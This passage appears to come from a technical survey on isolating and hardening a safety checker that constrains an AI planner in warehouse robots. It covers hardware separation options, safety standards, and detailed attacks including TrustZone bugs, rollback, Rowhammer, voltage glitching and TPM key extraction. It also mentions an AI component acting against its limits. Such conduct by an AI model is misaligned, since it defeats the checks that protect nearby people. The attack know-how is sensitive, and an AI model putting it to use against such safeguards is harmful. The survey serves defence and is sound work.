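They wrote the rules for switching between these modes as a formal model and proved that it meets five safety requirements. The proof covers the switching logic, including some combinations of two or three faults. It does not show that the sensors would detect those faults in a real car, or that the emergency stop would be safe in traffic.

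NVIDIA proposed a similar division for factories that use IGX Orin. A robot arm keeps its own controller for emergency stops, while the IGX board monitors the area through cameras and can request a protective stop before anyone gets too close. If the AI component fails, the emergency stop still works, but the factory loses the early warning.

The five arrangements compare as follows.

| Where the checker runs | What it shares with the AI component | Time for a switch or message | Added hardware |
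|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Linux kernel, cores, caches, memory, clock, power | Usually microseconds, but Linux decides when the checker runs | None |
| Hypervisor | Hypervisor, some caches, memory, clock, power, and sometimes cores | 10 µs or less for most round trips on Nesti and colleagues' rover | None, if the chip supports virtual machines |
| TrustZone | Usually cores, caches, clock and power | From 27 µs including the check (CyFence) to 66 ms through Linux and OP-TEE | None, if the chip has the full set of TrustZone controllers |
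| Safety island | The piece of silicon, its package and its cooling, and sometimes memory | No switch; a message through shared memory | Extra cores and memory on the chip |
| Separate chip | The battery, and often the board and sensors | No switch; about 13 µs to send 16 bytes at 10 megabits per second | A microcontroller with its own clock, power supply and wiring |

The times measure different work, so they can't be used to rank the methods by speed. The figure for the separate chip is only the calculated time to send 128 bits over the wire, and software at each end adds to it. The warehouse robot's maker is more likely to base the decision to add a second chip on cost, space and the effort of connecting the sensors than on speed.

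### Safety and security

Functional safety guards against random faults, such as a failing transistor, and systematic faults, such as a programming mistake. Security guards against an adversary who looks for a case the designers missed. Hopkins points out that neither property guarantees the other.

Lockstep cores detect random faults by comparing their results, but they do not detect an intruder who replaces the safety island's program, because both cores then run the malicious code and produce identical results. A safety island certified for random faults therefore needs secure boot and protected memory as much as any other processor, and the certificate does not show that it has them.

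Messages between a robot's controllers need protection against both accidental errors and deliberate tampering. Industrial safety protocols such as PROFIsafe add a checksum and a counter to each message, which reveal accidental damage, loss and repetition. But an intruder on the network can calculate a valid checksum for a false message because the calculation uses no secret key. NVIDIA's sensor link for IGX Thor combines a safety protocol with MACsec, which authenticates devices and encrypts the traffic.

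A TEE has the opposite weakness, because the circuits that enforce its isolation can fail and the TEE may not detect it. Fu and colleagues give the example of the translation lookaside buffer, a small memory in which the MMU keeps recently used page-table entries. If a bit there changes, the planner could access the checker's memory block even though every page table is correct. They recommend regular hardware self-tests for such faults.

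The distinction matters less to the person standing in front of the robot. For robots with learned behaviour, Feng and colleagues propose a single definition of safety that covers random faults, attacks, unusual surroundings and errors in the model. This is a reasonable goal for the whole machine, but engineers still need separate evidence for each part of the definition, because a failure rate doesn't measure how hard an intruder will try.

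### What the standards and the law ask

IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010) applies to safety-related electronics in any industry. For a safety function that works continuously, SIL 3 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours on average, and SIL 2 requires fewer than one per million. A fleet of 1,000 warehouse robots running day and night accumulates 8.76 million hours a year, so about one checker a year would be expected to fail dangerously at the SIL 3 limit and about nine at the SIL 2 limit. Such a failure would lead to an injury only if there were also a bad command and a person in the way.

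No such rate exists for programming mistakes, so the standard addresses them through development practices such as reviews, testing and documented requirements. ISO 13849, which covers the safety-related parts of machine controls, also defines standard architectures. In one of them, Category 3, no single fault may disable the safety function. A checker with one core and no outside help would fail this requirement because the broken multiplier alone disables it.

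ISO 26262 applies to road vehicles, and its second edition appeared in 2018. Software developed to different safety levels may share a chip if the engineers can show *freedom from interference*, which means that a failure in one part cannot spread to another and violate a safety requirement. For software, the standard lists three ways in which this could happen:

- *Memory:* the planner overwrites the braking rate. TrustZone or an MMU prevents this.
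- *Timing:* the planner keeps the processor busy. A secure timer or a separate core prevents this.
- *Communication:* the checker receives an old or damaged command. A sequence number and a checksum detect this.

Under ISO 26262, two parts are *independent* only if they have freedom from interference and common-cause failures have also been ruled out. Engineers can then split one strict safety requirement between the two parts and develop each to a lower safety integrity level. Two TrustZone worlds on the same core may achieve freedom from interference, but they are not independent without further protection against hardware faults. Safety islands and external microcontrollers make independence much easier to argue.

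Neither standard was written for neural networks. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, discusses both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. The warehouse checker is an example of the second. Because TR 5469 is a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements. Its successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements. NVIDIA, which says it leads the work on the specification, still called it "upcoming" at the Halos launch.

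The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, is due to replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Unlike most functional-safety standards, it covers accidents and attacks in the same set of requirements. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and deliberate corruption. A machine must be able to identify the software it needs for safe operation and keep evidence of interventions in that software. The regulation does not prescribe TrustZone, a TPM or a second processor, but secure boot and a measured record of start-up could help a manufacturer meet these requirements.

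The regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partly "self-evolving" behaviour. The rule does not cover the warehouse checker, because it uses a fixed formula. The rule might apply if the checker's maker replaced the laser scanner with a neural network that recognises people, depending on whether a network that no longer learns after sale counts as self-evolving.

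## Attacks that need only software

An intruder who takes over the warehouse robot's planner, or an AI component that acts against its limits, may go on to control all of Linux but cannot connect a probe to the circuit board. A safety checker is therefore most likely to face attacks that need only software. An intruder who gets into one robot over the network can also repeat the attack on every robot with the same software.

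From Linux, the attacker can send requests to the secure world and load old programs that the maker signed. The attacker can also compete with the secure world for caches and memory or, on some chips, change the clock and voltage. Researchers have demonstrated each kind of attack.

### Bugs in secure-world software

TrustZone does not separate programs within the secure world, so an intruder may be able to reach the checker's memory through any program there that mishandles a request.

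In *SoK*, Cerdeira, Santos and colleagues (2020) collected 207 bug reports from 2013 to mid-2018. The reports covered secure-world software that Qualcomm, Trustonic, Huawei, NVIDIA and Linaro (the organisation behind OP-TEE) produced for Cortex-A chips. Of the reported bugs, 124 were listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. The researchers counted 53 as critical, meaning a severity score of at least 9 out of 10.

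| Software | CVE entries | Critical | Share critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm's secure world | 92 | 52 | 57% |
| All other secure-world software | 32 | 1 | 3% |
| Linux | 1,647 | 242 | 15% |

Cerdeira and colleagues conclude that secure-world developers worked less carefully than the developers of other operating systems. However, nearly all the critical flaws were Qualcomm's, and the researchers warn that Qualcomm may simply have reported its flaws more diligently. Of 187 reports of programming errors, 121 involved values the software failed to check properly, such as a length or an address. Most of these errors were in trusted applications or the trusted kernel, and only two were in the secure monitor.

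An intruder could often turn a small error into full control because the secure world lacked common defences. Modern operating systems load programs at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker doesn't know where to find useful code. Trustonic loaded every trusted application at the same address, and Qualcomm's method allowed only about 512 possible addresses. Huawei's system also lacked stack cookies, which are secret values that reveal when a program has written past the end of a buffer. Beniamini (2017), of Google's Project Zero, had already found that the two main secure-world systems on Android phones lagged behind modern operating systems.

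The secure world was also bigger than its designers intended. On a Google Pixel XL, Qualcomm's core software took up 1.6 megabytes and its trusted applications another 2.7. By comparison, a Linux kernel took up 19 megabytes and seL4 less than 0.2. One trusted application, which decrypted protected video, accepted 70 commands. An attacker who exploited a flaw in it could then take over the secure kernel or Linux, because Qualcomm let every trusted application use every system call.

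These figures describe phones from about a decade ago, and some of the gaps have closed. For example, release notes from Trusted Firmware (2024) mention a stack protector for OP-TEE's trusted applications, which the survey had found missing. But developers still make the same kinds of mistake. *What You Trust Is Insecure* (2025) examined 241 open-source projects for TrustZone and Intel's SGX and found insecure practices, such as missing input checks and hard-coded passwords, in 25.3 per cent of them. Open-source projects aren't necessarily finished products, so the share in commercial devices may differ.

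### OP-TEE and Trusted Firmware-M

Several flaws disclosed in 2026 affect OP-TEE up to version 4.10.0. Debian's *CVE-2026-71969* describes one in OP-TEE's RSA encryption code. The code subtracts the input's length from the key's length to find where to start writing. With a 256-byte key and a 300-byte input, the result is −44, so the code starts writing 44 bytes before the buffer, in the secure kernel's memory. Only a malicious trusted application can use this flaw. A planner on Linux would first have to take over a trusted application, perhaps through a separate flaw in the one that stores cryptographic keys. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-33317* rates that flaw at 8.7 out of 10.

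According to Debian's *CVE-2026-42546*, another flaw leaks a little of the secure world's memory each time it occurs, until the secure world can no longer serve its applications and the device needs a restart. This could stop a checker while the robot is moving. A checker that reserves all its memory at start-up is less exposed.

According to the advisories, version 4.11.0 contains the fixes, but Jens announced on the project's mailing list that the maintainers had postponed its release from 17 June to 16 October 2026 because no core maintainer was available. A robot maker who doesn't want to wait has to take the individual fixes from the development code, test them and sign a new release.

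Trusted Firmware-M is open-source secure-world software for Cortex-M microcontrollers. On chips with two cores, the normal world can send it requests through a mailbox in shared memory. Versions up to 2.1.0 did not check the addresses in these messages, according to CVE-2024-45746. After each request, the secure side wrote the length of its answer to an address supplied by the sender. An attacker could use this to overwrite secure memory and take control of the firmware. Running the secure side on its own core did not prevent the attack, because the attacker only had to send it a message. The software on a safety island could contain the same mistake.

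### Trusted programs that misuse their privilege

The secure world can access normal memory, and a Linux program can try to exploit this access. *BOOMERANG* (Machiry, Gustafson and colleagues, 2017) describes how. Suppose the planner calls a trusted application to encrypt some data and supplies an output address that belongs to another Linux program. The trusted application can check that the address is outside secure memory, but it can't determine which Linux program owns it, so it overwrites the other program's data. An ordinary program could use such flaws to read or change the memory of other programs and even of the Linux kernel.

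This attack threatens a checker that runs in its own virtual machine under a hypervisor, because the checker's memory is then in the normal world. An intruder in Linux could use the trusted application to write to that memory, unless the hypervisor inspects the addresses in every call to the secure world. If the checker is in secure memory instead, the attack doesn't target it, so a designer who already treats Linux as hostile might not worry about the attack.

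*MATEE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that OP-TEE has closed this route. Each request must state whether a value is an address or a number, the trusted application checks this, and every address must lie in memory set aside for sharing. The protection is weaker on systems that leave some of these checks to the individual trusted application. *Not To Be Trusted*, a December 2025 conference talk by 0ddc0de, gannimo and Philipp, reported that trusted applications on Android phones often confuse addresses with numbers. It said that because of this error, and because old trusted applications still load, an attacker who controls the Linux kernel has many published flaws to choose from on most devices.

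A related problem remains in OP-TEE, where a trusted application may serve several Linux programs and keep data for all of them but cannot reliably tell the programs apart. If a maintenance program sets a lower speed limit for a narrow aisle, and the checker stores the limit in a variable shared by all its connections, the planner could open its own connection and raise the limit.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues attach a cryptographic tag to the identifiers that programs use to retrieve their data. The tag depends on which program made the original request, so another program cannot use the identifier. This slowed their tests by an average of 2.19 per cent and added 984 lines to the TCB. But the secure world gets each program's identity from the Linux kernel, so the method fails if an intruder controls that kernel. The warehouse checker should instead accept a new speed limit only if the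 engineers have signed it, and should never accept one above the limit built into its code.

### Old versions that still load

A fix does not help if an intruder can reinstall the version that had the flaw. Trusted applications are especially exposed because many systems load them from Linux's storage. An intruder who has compromised Linux can replace the current copy with an old one that still has a valid signature from the maker.

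In *Spill the TeA*, Busch, Mao and Payer (2024) measured how often Android phones accept old, vulnerable versions of trusted applications. They extracted 35,541 trusted applications from 1,330 firmware images of five brands and looked for versions with any of 37 known flaws. In 2,582 cases, a phone model had accepted a vulnerable version after a fix was available, and in 265 of those cases the latest firmware still did. The researchers also broke into two secure-world systems on fully updated phones.

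Samsung told the researchers that it prevents such rollbacks on models released after the Galaxy S22, but could not add the protection to the older phones they had reported. Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and MediaTek had not replied when the paper appeared. In their 2025 talk, 0ddc0de and colleagues used an old trusted application on a fully updated Xiaomi Redmi Note 11, then exploited a second flaw to gain the highest privilege level in the secure world. The phone's secure kernel is based on a microkernel, but that small design did not prevent the attack.

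Rollback counters can also reveal which applications had serious flaws. Makers in the study often raised a counter only after fixing such a flaw, so an attacker could examine that application and then attack other models that still accepted the old version. A maker with several robot models should therefore raise the counter on all of them at about the same time.

The protection can also fail without anyone noticing. Debian's *CVE-2026-44362* describes an error in OP-TEE from version 3.20.0 onwards. It affects makers who sign applications with subkeys, secondary keys authorised by a main key. The loader never copied the subkey's version number into the record it used for the check, so the number there stayed at zero and the device accepted applications signed with old or revoked subkeys.

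### Leaks of secrets

Programs that share hardware can leak information to each other through small delays. In one type of attack, a normal-world program fills part of the cache with its own data, lets the secure world run, then times how long rereading the data takes. A slow read shows that the secure world used that part of the cache. If a cryptographic routine looks up different table entries for different keys, enough measurements can reveal the key. Cerdeira and colleagues list experiments that recovered complete 128-bit keys, in two cases from secure software that the researchers had written themselves. Another experiment used the branch predictor, which predicts where a program will jump next, to recover a 256-bit private key from Qualcomm's key store on a Nexus 5X phone.

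Many microcontrollers have no such cache, but their bus can leak information too. *BUSted* (Rodrigues, Oliveira and Pinto, 2024) attacked a Cortex-M33 with TrustZone running Trusted Firmware-M. If the processor and a DMA engine request the same memory in the same clock cycle, one has to wait. A DMA engine controlled by the normal world can therefore reveal when secure code accesses that memory. If the code's path depends on a secret, the pattern of delays shows which path it took.

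Software errors can also leak secrets. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-45614* (2026), OP-TEE did not check that a public key supplied by a caller was a point on the correct elliptic curve. By supplying specially chosen invalid keys, an attacker could learn the private key's remainders after division by various numbers. Enough of these remainders determine the key. For example, a private key below 105 that leaves remainders 2, 3 and 2 after division by 3, 5 and 7 must be 23.

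The warehouse checker could still work safely despite all of these leaks if it held no secrets. Its braking rate and formula can be public, and the planner already receives the distance to the nearest person from the scanner. But if the checker authenticates its commands with the sealed motor key, an intruder who learned the key and could send messages to the motor controller could command the motor without the checker's approval. The checker doesn't need this key if the designer can give the secure world sole control of the motor connection.

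A checker that must hold a key should use cryptographic code whose timing and memory accesses do not depend on the key's value. The designer can also reserve part of the cache for the secure world, or keep the checker's data in a memory block that the normal world's DMA engines can't use.

### Faults that software can cause

A loss of integrity is more dangerous to the checker, because an attacker can then change what it does. Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo (2017), in *CLKSCREW*, showed that software can make a processor miscalculate. Phones save energy by adjusting each core's frequency *f* and voltage *V*. A circuit gives correct results only if

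1/*f* ≥ *t*_path(*V*) + *t*_setup

Here *t*_path is how long a signal takes to pass through the slowest part of the circuit, and *t*_setup is how long the result must stay stable before the circuit stores it. At 2 gigahertz, the two must total at most 0.5 nanoseconds. Suppose they total 0.45 nanoseconds at the normal voltage. If an attacker lowers the voltage and the total rises to 0.55 nanoseconds, the circuit may store a wrong value.

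On a Nexus 6 phone, the Linux kernel could set frequencies and voltages outside the safe range, and neither the regulators nor TrustZone prevented it. Researchers used this to cause errors in the secure world's calculations, which let them extract an encryption key and load code without a valid signature.

In the warehouse robot, a single error in the stopping-distance calculation would do limited harm, because the checker might approve one bad command but would calculate again 20 milliseconds later. An error in the signature check is worse because it could let the attacker replace the checker permanently. Cerdeira and colleagues suggest limiting frequency and voltage in the driver or the hardware. For the robot, the limits must be in hardware or secure software, because an intruder who controls Linux can change its drivers.

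Rowhammer is another way to cause faults. A program that reads some rows of a DRAM chip very rapidly can flip bits in neighbouring rows that it has no permission to access. In one experiment, a Linux kernel module damaged a private key stored just inside secure memory, and the researchers worked out the key from the resulting faulty signature. The same method could change the checker's braking rate. If the checker stored the rate as the whole number 2, one flipped bit could turn it into 18, and the checker would apply the brakes much too late.

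Leaving a strip of unused memory along the boundary between the worlds makes this attack much harder. The checker can also store a second copy of each limit elsewhere and brake if the copies differ. The smaller warehouse robot's checker is in on-chip static memory, which Rowhammer doesn't affect.

An attacker can also bypass TrustZone through an accelerator or DMA engine that can send secure requests directly. The risk is greatest on chips that combine a processor with an FPGA, because the designer has to build part of the protection. Cerdeira and colleagues cite a study in which small malicious changes to the FPGA's circuits enabled six different attacks on TrustZone. In another study, a malicious circuit broke secure boot. If Linux can load new accelerator designs into the FPGA, an intruder who controls Linux can load a malicious circuit. The secure world should therefore control which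 designs the FPGA accepts, and the accelerator should use a port that can send only non-secure requests.

### Flaws in TPMs

Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2020), in *TPM-FAIL*, found that two TPMs leaked their signing keys through timing. For each elliptic-curve signature, a TPM chooses a new random number *k* and calculates

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*

where *d* is the private key, *h* is the hash of the message, *n* is a public constant and *r* and *s* form the signature. Anyone who knows *k* for one signature can calculate *d*. The TPMs took less time when *k* began with several zero bits, so the fastest signatures revealed part of *k*. The researchers combined these partial values to find the key. They needed about 1,300 signatures for Intel's firmware TPM and fewer than 40,000 for a chip from STMicroelectronics that had passed a formal security certification. Both companies issued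 firmware updates.

An intruder who obtained the robot's signing key this way could forge quotes with approved PCR values. The operator would then trust an altered robot, but the leak would not by itself change the checker or release the sealed motor key. Updating the TPM does not protect a key that has already leaked, so the operator must also replace the key.

Memory errors in the Trusted Computing Group's reference code can spread to every product based on it. Two errors disclosed in 2023, CVE-2023-1017 and CVE-2023-1018, let a malformed command write or read two bytes past the end of a buffer. The write could crash the TPM or possibly let an attacker run code inside it. On a discrete chip, the damage stays within the TPM. A firmware TPM runs in the secure world, so an attacker might use the error as a first step towards the checker. The group published fixes for both errors.

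An OP-TEE flaw from 2025 threatens the checker more directly. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-46733* (2025) explains that OP-TEE's firmware TPM keeps its PCRs in working memory and relies on a Linux program to store its files. An intruder who replaced that program could crash the TPM by sending it false replies. The TPM then reloaded with empty PCRs, and the intruder could enter the measurements of an approved start-up.

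This would defeat the robot's protection of the sealed motor key. The checker blocks later requests for the key by extending a PCR with an arbitrary number, but the crash erases that number too. An intruder could then restore the approved values, unseal the key and send authenticated commands to the motor controller. A fix is available. The Jetson firmware TPM also runs on OP-TEE, so a maker who uses it should confirm with NVIDIA that its version is not affected.

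### Narrowing the checker's interface

Most of these attacks begin with a request that secure software accepts. The smaller warehouse robot's checker doesn't need callable functions, because a secure timer starts it and it reads the planner's command from a mailbox. The designer can therefore remove the non-secure callable region from the memory map. The planner can then influence the checker only through a speed and a sequence number, neither of which is an address. The secure world should contain no other services unless the robot needs them.

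An intruder can exploit even a single number. If the checker reads the speed as a floating-point value, the intruder can send "not a number" (NaN). Any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a checker that rejects speeds below 0 or above 2 would accept it. Using whole millimetres per second avoids this problem, but squaring the speed can then cause an overflow. In 32-bit arithmetic, the square of 65,536 is 0, so the calculated braking distance would also be 0. The checker must therefore test the range of the copied speed before doing any calculation with it.

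A memory-safe language such as Rust prevents many buffer errors, but neither it nor a proof of the checker's code would correct a wrong hardware setting. If the chip allows it, the start-up code should also lock the memory, DMA, clock and voltage settings before the planner runs.

The maker also needs a way to deliver fixes quickly, including those for OP-TEE or the TPM, and to block the old versions. The OP-TEE subkey error shows why the blocking needs its own test. Before each release, the engineers should try to install the previous version on a test robot whose counter they have raised, and confirm that the robot rejects it.

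## Attacks by someone holding the device

Robots, cars and drones, unlike servers in a locked, guarded room, operate where other people can open their cases. A warehouse robot's owner may want it to drive faster than the safety checker allows. A thief can keep a robot for as long as an attack takes, and a repairer works directly on its circuit board. All of them can attach equipment to the power supply or to the wires between chips, which someone who has only broken into Linux cannot do.

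Some attackers who hold the device only want it to work. *Unbricking SHIELD TV (2015) with a Bootrom Exploit* (yifan.lu, 2022) describes a media player that no longer started. Its recovery mode accepted only software signed with the manufacturer's key, so the owner turned to a flaw in the chip to get around the signature check. An owner could use the same kind of flaw to remove a speed limit.

The worst attack for people near the robots disables the checker and works on every robot of the same model. An attack does less harm if it only extracts a secret or if someone has to repeat it on each robot.

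In the crudest physical attack, the owner bypasses the chip by disconnecting the motors and wiring them to another controller. The sealed motor key makes this harder, but the owner can replace the motor controller too. Security features on the main chip cannot prevent that, and can only make it harder to alter the checker without leaving a visible trace.

### How a voltage drop skips a check

A typical microcontroller needs a steady supply of about 3.3 volts. A brief drop can cause the same timing errors as CLKSCREW, the software attack on a phone's frequency and voltage settings. The processor may then skip an instruction, misread data or save a wrong value. Causing such errors on purpose is called fault injection, and attackers can also do it with a disturbed clock signal, an electromagnetic pulse or a laser.

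During secure boot, the start-up code checks the signature on the warehouse checker's software. If the signature is wrong, one instruction jumps to a routine that stops the robot. If a voltage drop makes the processor skip that jump, it continues with the next instruction, which starts the altered checker even though the signature check detected the alteration.

The attacker has to hit one particular instruction, so most of the work is finding the right moment and length for the disturbance. After a failed attempt, the attacker can restart the chip and try again. The 2021 survey *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* reports a test by the security company NCC Group on a MediaTek chip with a Cortex-A53 core. A voltage drop made the chip skip a signature check and run an unauthorised start-up component in 15 to 23 per cent of attempts. The component ran at the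 chip's highest privilege level. According to the survey, the same method might load an unauthorised TEE image, which on the robot would contain the checker.

As with faults caused by software, a fault during start-up does more harm than one while the robot is driving, because it can leave an altered checker in control until the next restart. The signature check runs again at every restart, so the attacker must either repeat the fault each time or hide a small circuit in the robot that does so.

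### Four faults in one start-up

On a microcontroller with TrustZone, a few instructions at start-up switch on the separation between the secure and non-secure worlds. Chip makers add checks so that skipping one of these instructions doesn't help an attacker. Many designers assumed that an attacker could not reliably cause several faults in the same start-up. *Oops..! I Glitched It Again!* (Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi, 2023) tested this assumption on STMicroelectronics' STM32L5, Atmel's SAML11, and NXP's LPC55S69 and RT600.

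Attacking the NXP chips required the most faults. These chips store the setting that activates the bus firewall in two registers and detect any mismatch. The researchers therefore had to make the processor skip the steps that activate the SAU, activate the firewall, write the firewall's duplicate register and prepare the switch to the non-secure state. They ran two sets of a million attempts and averaged the results.

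| Protections defeated in the same start-up | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| SAU | 45.1% |
| SAU and bus firewall | 2.5% |
| SAU, firewall and duplicate register | 0.23% |
| All of these, and the switch to the non-secure state | 0.0003% |

The extra checks made success about 150,000 times less likely than with one fault. But a million attempts took a day and a half, so the full attack succeeded about twice a day. Finding the right timing beforehand took 3.5 to 14 hours. After a successful attack, software meant for the normal world could use all secure memory and devices. On the smaller warehouse robot, the planner could change the braking rate or write directly to the motor timer.

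The researchers attacked NXP's published example software. An attacker would need to search for the timing again for robots with different start-up code, but one who can reproduce the relevant code can do the search on a chip of the same type and reuse the result. The attacker would still have to attack each robot after every restart, unless they found a way to make the change permanent. Waiting half a day at every start is impractical for an owner who wants a faster robot, but not for a thief who needs only one success to copy a secret. Attacking the STM32L5 and SAML11 required only some of these faults.

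Saß and colleagues propose defending against this by adding random delays before the critical instructions, so that the timing changes at each start. A delay of 0 to 9 clock cycles before each of two instructions gives 100 combinations, which they estimate reduces the attacker's chance of success to a hundredth of what it was. This works only if the attacker cannot measure the delays.

### The RP2350 challenge

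Raspberry Pi released the RP2350 microcontroller, which has two Cortex-M33 cores and TrustZone, in August 2024. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Security through Transparency*, describe its dedicated defences against fault injection. Its glitch detectors stop the chip when they sense a disturbance in the supply voltage, and its redundancy coprocessor supports repeated checks and random delays. The chip also has secure boot, and one-time-programmable memory that holds keys and security settings.

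The company offered $10,000 to the first person who could extract a secret from that memory within a month. Nobody did, so it doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. In January 2025, Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reported four valid entries, and the company paid each the full $20,000. The security firm Hextree, which Raspberry Pi had commissioned to test the chip, found a fifth attack, and all five required physical access.

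| Method | What the attacker gained | What it could do to a checker | Fixed in the 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting power to the one-time memory | Disabled cores and debugging switched back on | Read its secrets and take control of the chip | Yes |
| Voltage drop during a reboot command | Unsigned software ran | Replace it | Yes |
| Laser pulse during the signature check | Unsigned software ran | Replace it | Yes |
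| Imaging the memory with an ion beam | Stored bits, combined in pairs | Read its secrets | No |
| Two electromagnetic pulses | Reading and writing of locked memory | Read its secrets and perhaps change settings | Yes |

Aedan Cullen found the first break. When the RP2350 starts, it reads its security settings from the one-time memory. It also reads a known value nearby to test whether the memory has power. Cullen cut the memory's power at the right moment, and the memory kept returning the known value, which the chip used as its security settings. Those bits happened to permit debugging, though a different known value might have locked the chip instead.

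The start-up code that receives a reboot command was protected against faults, but the function that carries out the command relied on its inputs already being safe. Marius Muench made the chip skip one instruction in that function, so it started a program without checking its signature. Kévin Courdesses used a laser to cause a fault that made the chip hash a valid program while it prepared to run a different one. The laser did not trigger the glitch detectors.

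An ion-beam method from the company IOActive reveals only whether at least one bit in each neighbouring pair is 1. Designers can therefore hide a bit by storing 0 as the pair 0, 1 and 1 as the pair 1, 0, because both pairs look the same in the image. Raspberry Pi also advises spreading each secret over a larger block, in case someone learns to read the two bits separately.

Hextree found that the glitch detectors caught many voltage faults at their highest sensitivity but missed enough to make an attack feasible. Electromagnetic pulses did not disturb the detectors. Hextree could also measure the coprocessor's random delays from outside the chip, which weakens the case for the remedy that Saß and colleagues proposed. After these results, Raspberry Pi lowered its estimates of how well the detectors work, how hard it is to inject multiple faults, and the cost and complexity of laser attacks.

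Raspberry Pi released a revised chip, called A4, at the end of July 2025. According to its *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, the company changed the wiring layers to correct the read-only start-up code and the circuit around the one-time memory. It stopped making the first version and withdrew the remaining stock from its distributors. Chips already in products keep the old start-up code. Their owners can block Muench's and Hextree's attacks by changing settings, but the setting that blocks Hextree's also prevents firmware updates over USB. When Raspberry Pi announced the results, it had no such remedy for Cullen's or Courdesses' attacks.

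### What a TPM reveals to someone with the board

The TPM releases the robot's sealed motor key at every approved start. If the TPM is a discrete chip, the key travels to the processor over wires on the circuit board. *faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which researchers read the data on such wires with fairly inexpensive equipment.

TPM 2.0 allows the processor and the TPM to encrypt a secret while it crosses the bus, but the start-up code has to request this encryption. The code must also know the TPM's public key in advance, or an attacker could insert a device that poses as the TPM. Encryption mainly prevents eavesdropping, but the earlier researchers also interfered with the bus and got around the TPM's record of start-up.

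A firmware TPM has no exposed bus, so Jacob and colleagues attacked the processor that runs it. In AMD's PC chips, a small security processor runs the firmware TPM and keeps the TPM's encrypted data in a flash chip on the main board. A brief voltage drop made this processor accept the researchers' signing key instead of AMD's and run their program. The program extracted a secret that is different in every chip. The researchers used it to calculate the keys to the TPM's stored data and could then decrypt the secrets the TPM had sealed. PCR policies did not prevent this, because the TPM program that enforces them was no longer involved.

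The equipment cost about $195, and with practice the researchers needed two to three hours to attack a new device. Once they had a chip's secret, they could repeat the decryption in about 15 minutes by reading the flash chip again. They tested one laptop processor and two desktop processors. AMD cannot fix existing processors with an update, and the secret never changes, so someone who handled a robot before delivery could extract the secret and use it years later.

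The attack works on one device at a time, but it threatens that device's checker as well as its keys. The same fault let the researchers start a computer with altered firmware. They did not test robot computers such as NVIDIA's Jetson modules, but Jetson's firmware TPM also derives its secret from a fuse in the main chip, so a similar break early in start-up could expose that secret.

An attacker who reads a discrete TPM's bus can steal the motor key, but the key that signs quotes stays inside the TPM. An attacker who has the contents of a firmware TPM can copy both keys, and an altered robot could then pass the operator's checks. Jacob and colleagues therefore usually prefer a discrete TPM. They make an exception for systems that, like the robot, rely on the TPM alone to release a secret, because reading an unprotected bus is easier than attacking the processor.

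Laptop users can add a PIN. The researchers estimate that guessing a four-digit PIN takes 3.5 days with a discrete TPM, which limits the number of attempts, and half a second once the attacker knows the firmware TPM's contents. A robot that has to restart unattended can't use a PIN because nobody is there to enter it.

### A root of trust that nobody can patch

Unlike fault injection, exploiting a programming mistake in read-only start-up code can work every time. Some of NVIDIA's Tegra processors from before 2016 have such a mistake in BootROM, their root of trust. According to NVD's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, an attacker with access to the USB port who can force the device into recovery mode can overflow a buffer and run unverified code.

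SiliconANGLE's *‘Unpatchable’ Nvidia Tegra X-1 flaw affects Nintendo Switch and other devices* (2018) attributes the attack to the researcher Katherine Temkin. The flaw also affected Google's Pixel C tablet and NVIDIA's Shield media player. Nintendo had shipped about 15 million Switch consoles by then, all of them vulnerable, according to HotHardware's *Every Nintendo Switch Now Hackable Thanks To An Unpatchable NVIDIA Tegra Exploit*.

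Designers make start-up code read-only so that an intruder cannot change it, but then the manufacturer cannot correct it either. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, says that only newly manufactured consoles could receive a fix.

If the warehouse robot used such a chip, signing a new release or revoking an old key would not solve the problem, because the attacker's code runs before those checks. The code could start an altered checker and report the approved measurements to the TPM, so the operator would see a normal quote. The maker would have to replace the computers, physically block the USB ports, or move the checker to a separate processor with its own root of trust.

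An attacker would still need physical access to each robot. But Temkin's group published a tool that exploits the flaw, and others adapted it to repair older devices. Once such a tool exists, people who couldn't have found the flaw themselves can exploit it on any robot of the affected model.

Some flaws of this type may not require opening the case. Jacob and colleagues describe one in the read-only start-up code of AMD's first Ryzen generations. Exploiting it requires only the ability to write to the board's flash chip, without a voltage fault, and privileged software can do this on some computers. If a fleet of robots had such a weakness, an intruder on the network could repeat the attack across the fleet.

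### Keeping one stolen robot from exposing the rest

An attack on one robot endangers the others if they share a secret. If a maker gave the same motor key to 1,000 robots, a thief who extracted it from one could create valid commands for all of them. Sending the commands would still require a connection to each motor controller. The maker can avoid this risk by giving each robot its own key:

K_robot = KDF(K_factory, serial number)

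The factory key stays on a protected computer at the factory. Because the key derivation function is one-way, an attacker who extracts a stolen robot's key cannot use it to compute the factory key or any other robot's key. No robot stores the private key that signs software releases.

Giving each robot its own key is harder for software encryption. Makers often encrypt a release once and send the same file to every robot, so all the robots need the same key to decrypt it. A thief who obtains that key can read the checker's code and look for flaws to exploit over the network. The maker can encrypt each robot's copy separately, but this complicates updates. In either case, the checker's security should not depend on keeping its code secret.

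A chip can also leak its decryption key through small changes in power consumption. Attackers record these changes during many decryptions and compare them with what different keys would produce. The RP2350's decryption software splits sensitive values into random parts and changes the order of its operations to make the key harder to infer. Raspberry Pi opened a second $20,000 challenge in July 2025 to test these defences. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* reported no winner after almost six months. The company then switched off the random ordering to make the attack easier and extended the deadline to 31 October 2026. The lack of an early winner is encouraging but weak evidence, because nobody claimed the first challenge's prize in its first month either.

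### How much the countermeasures add

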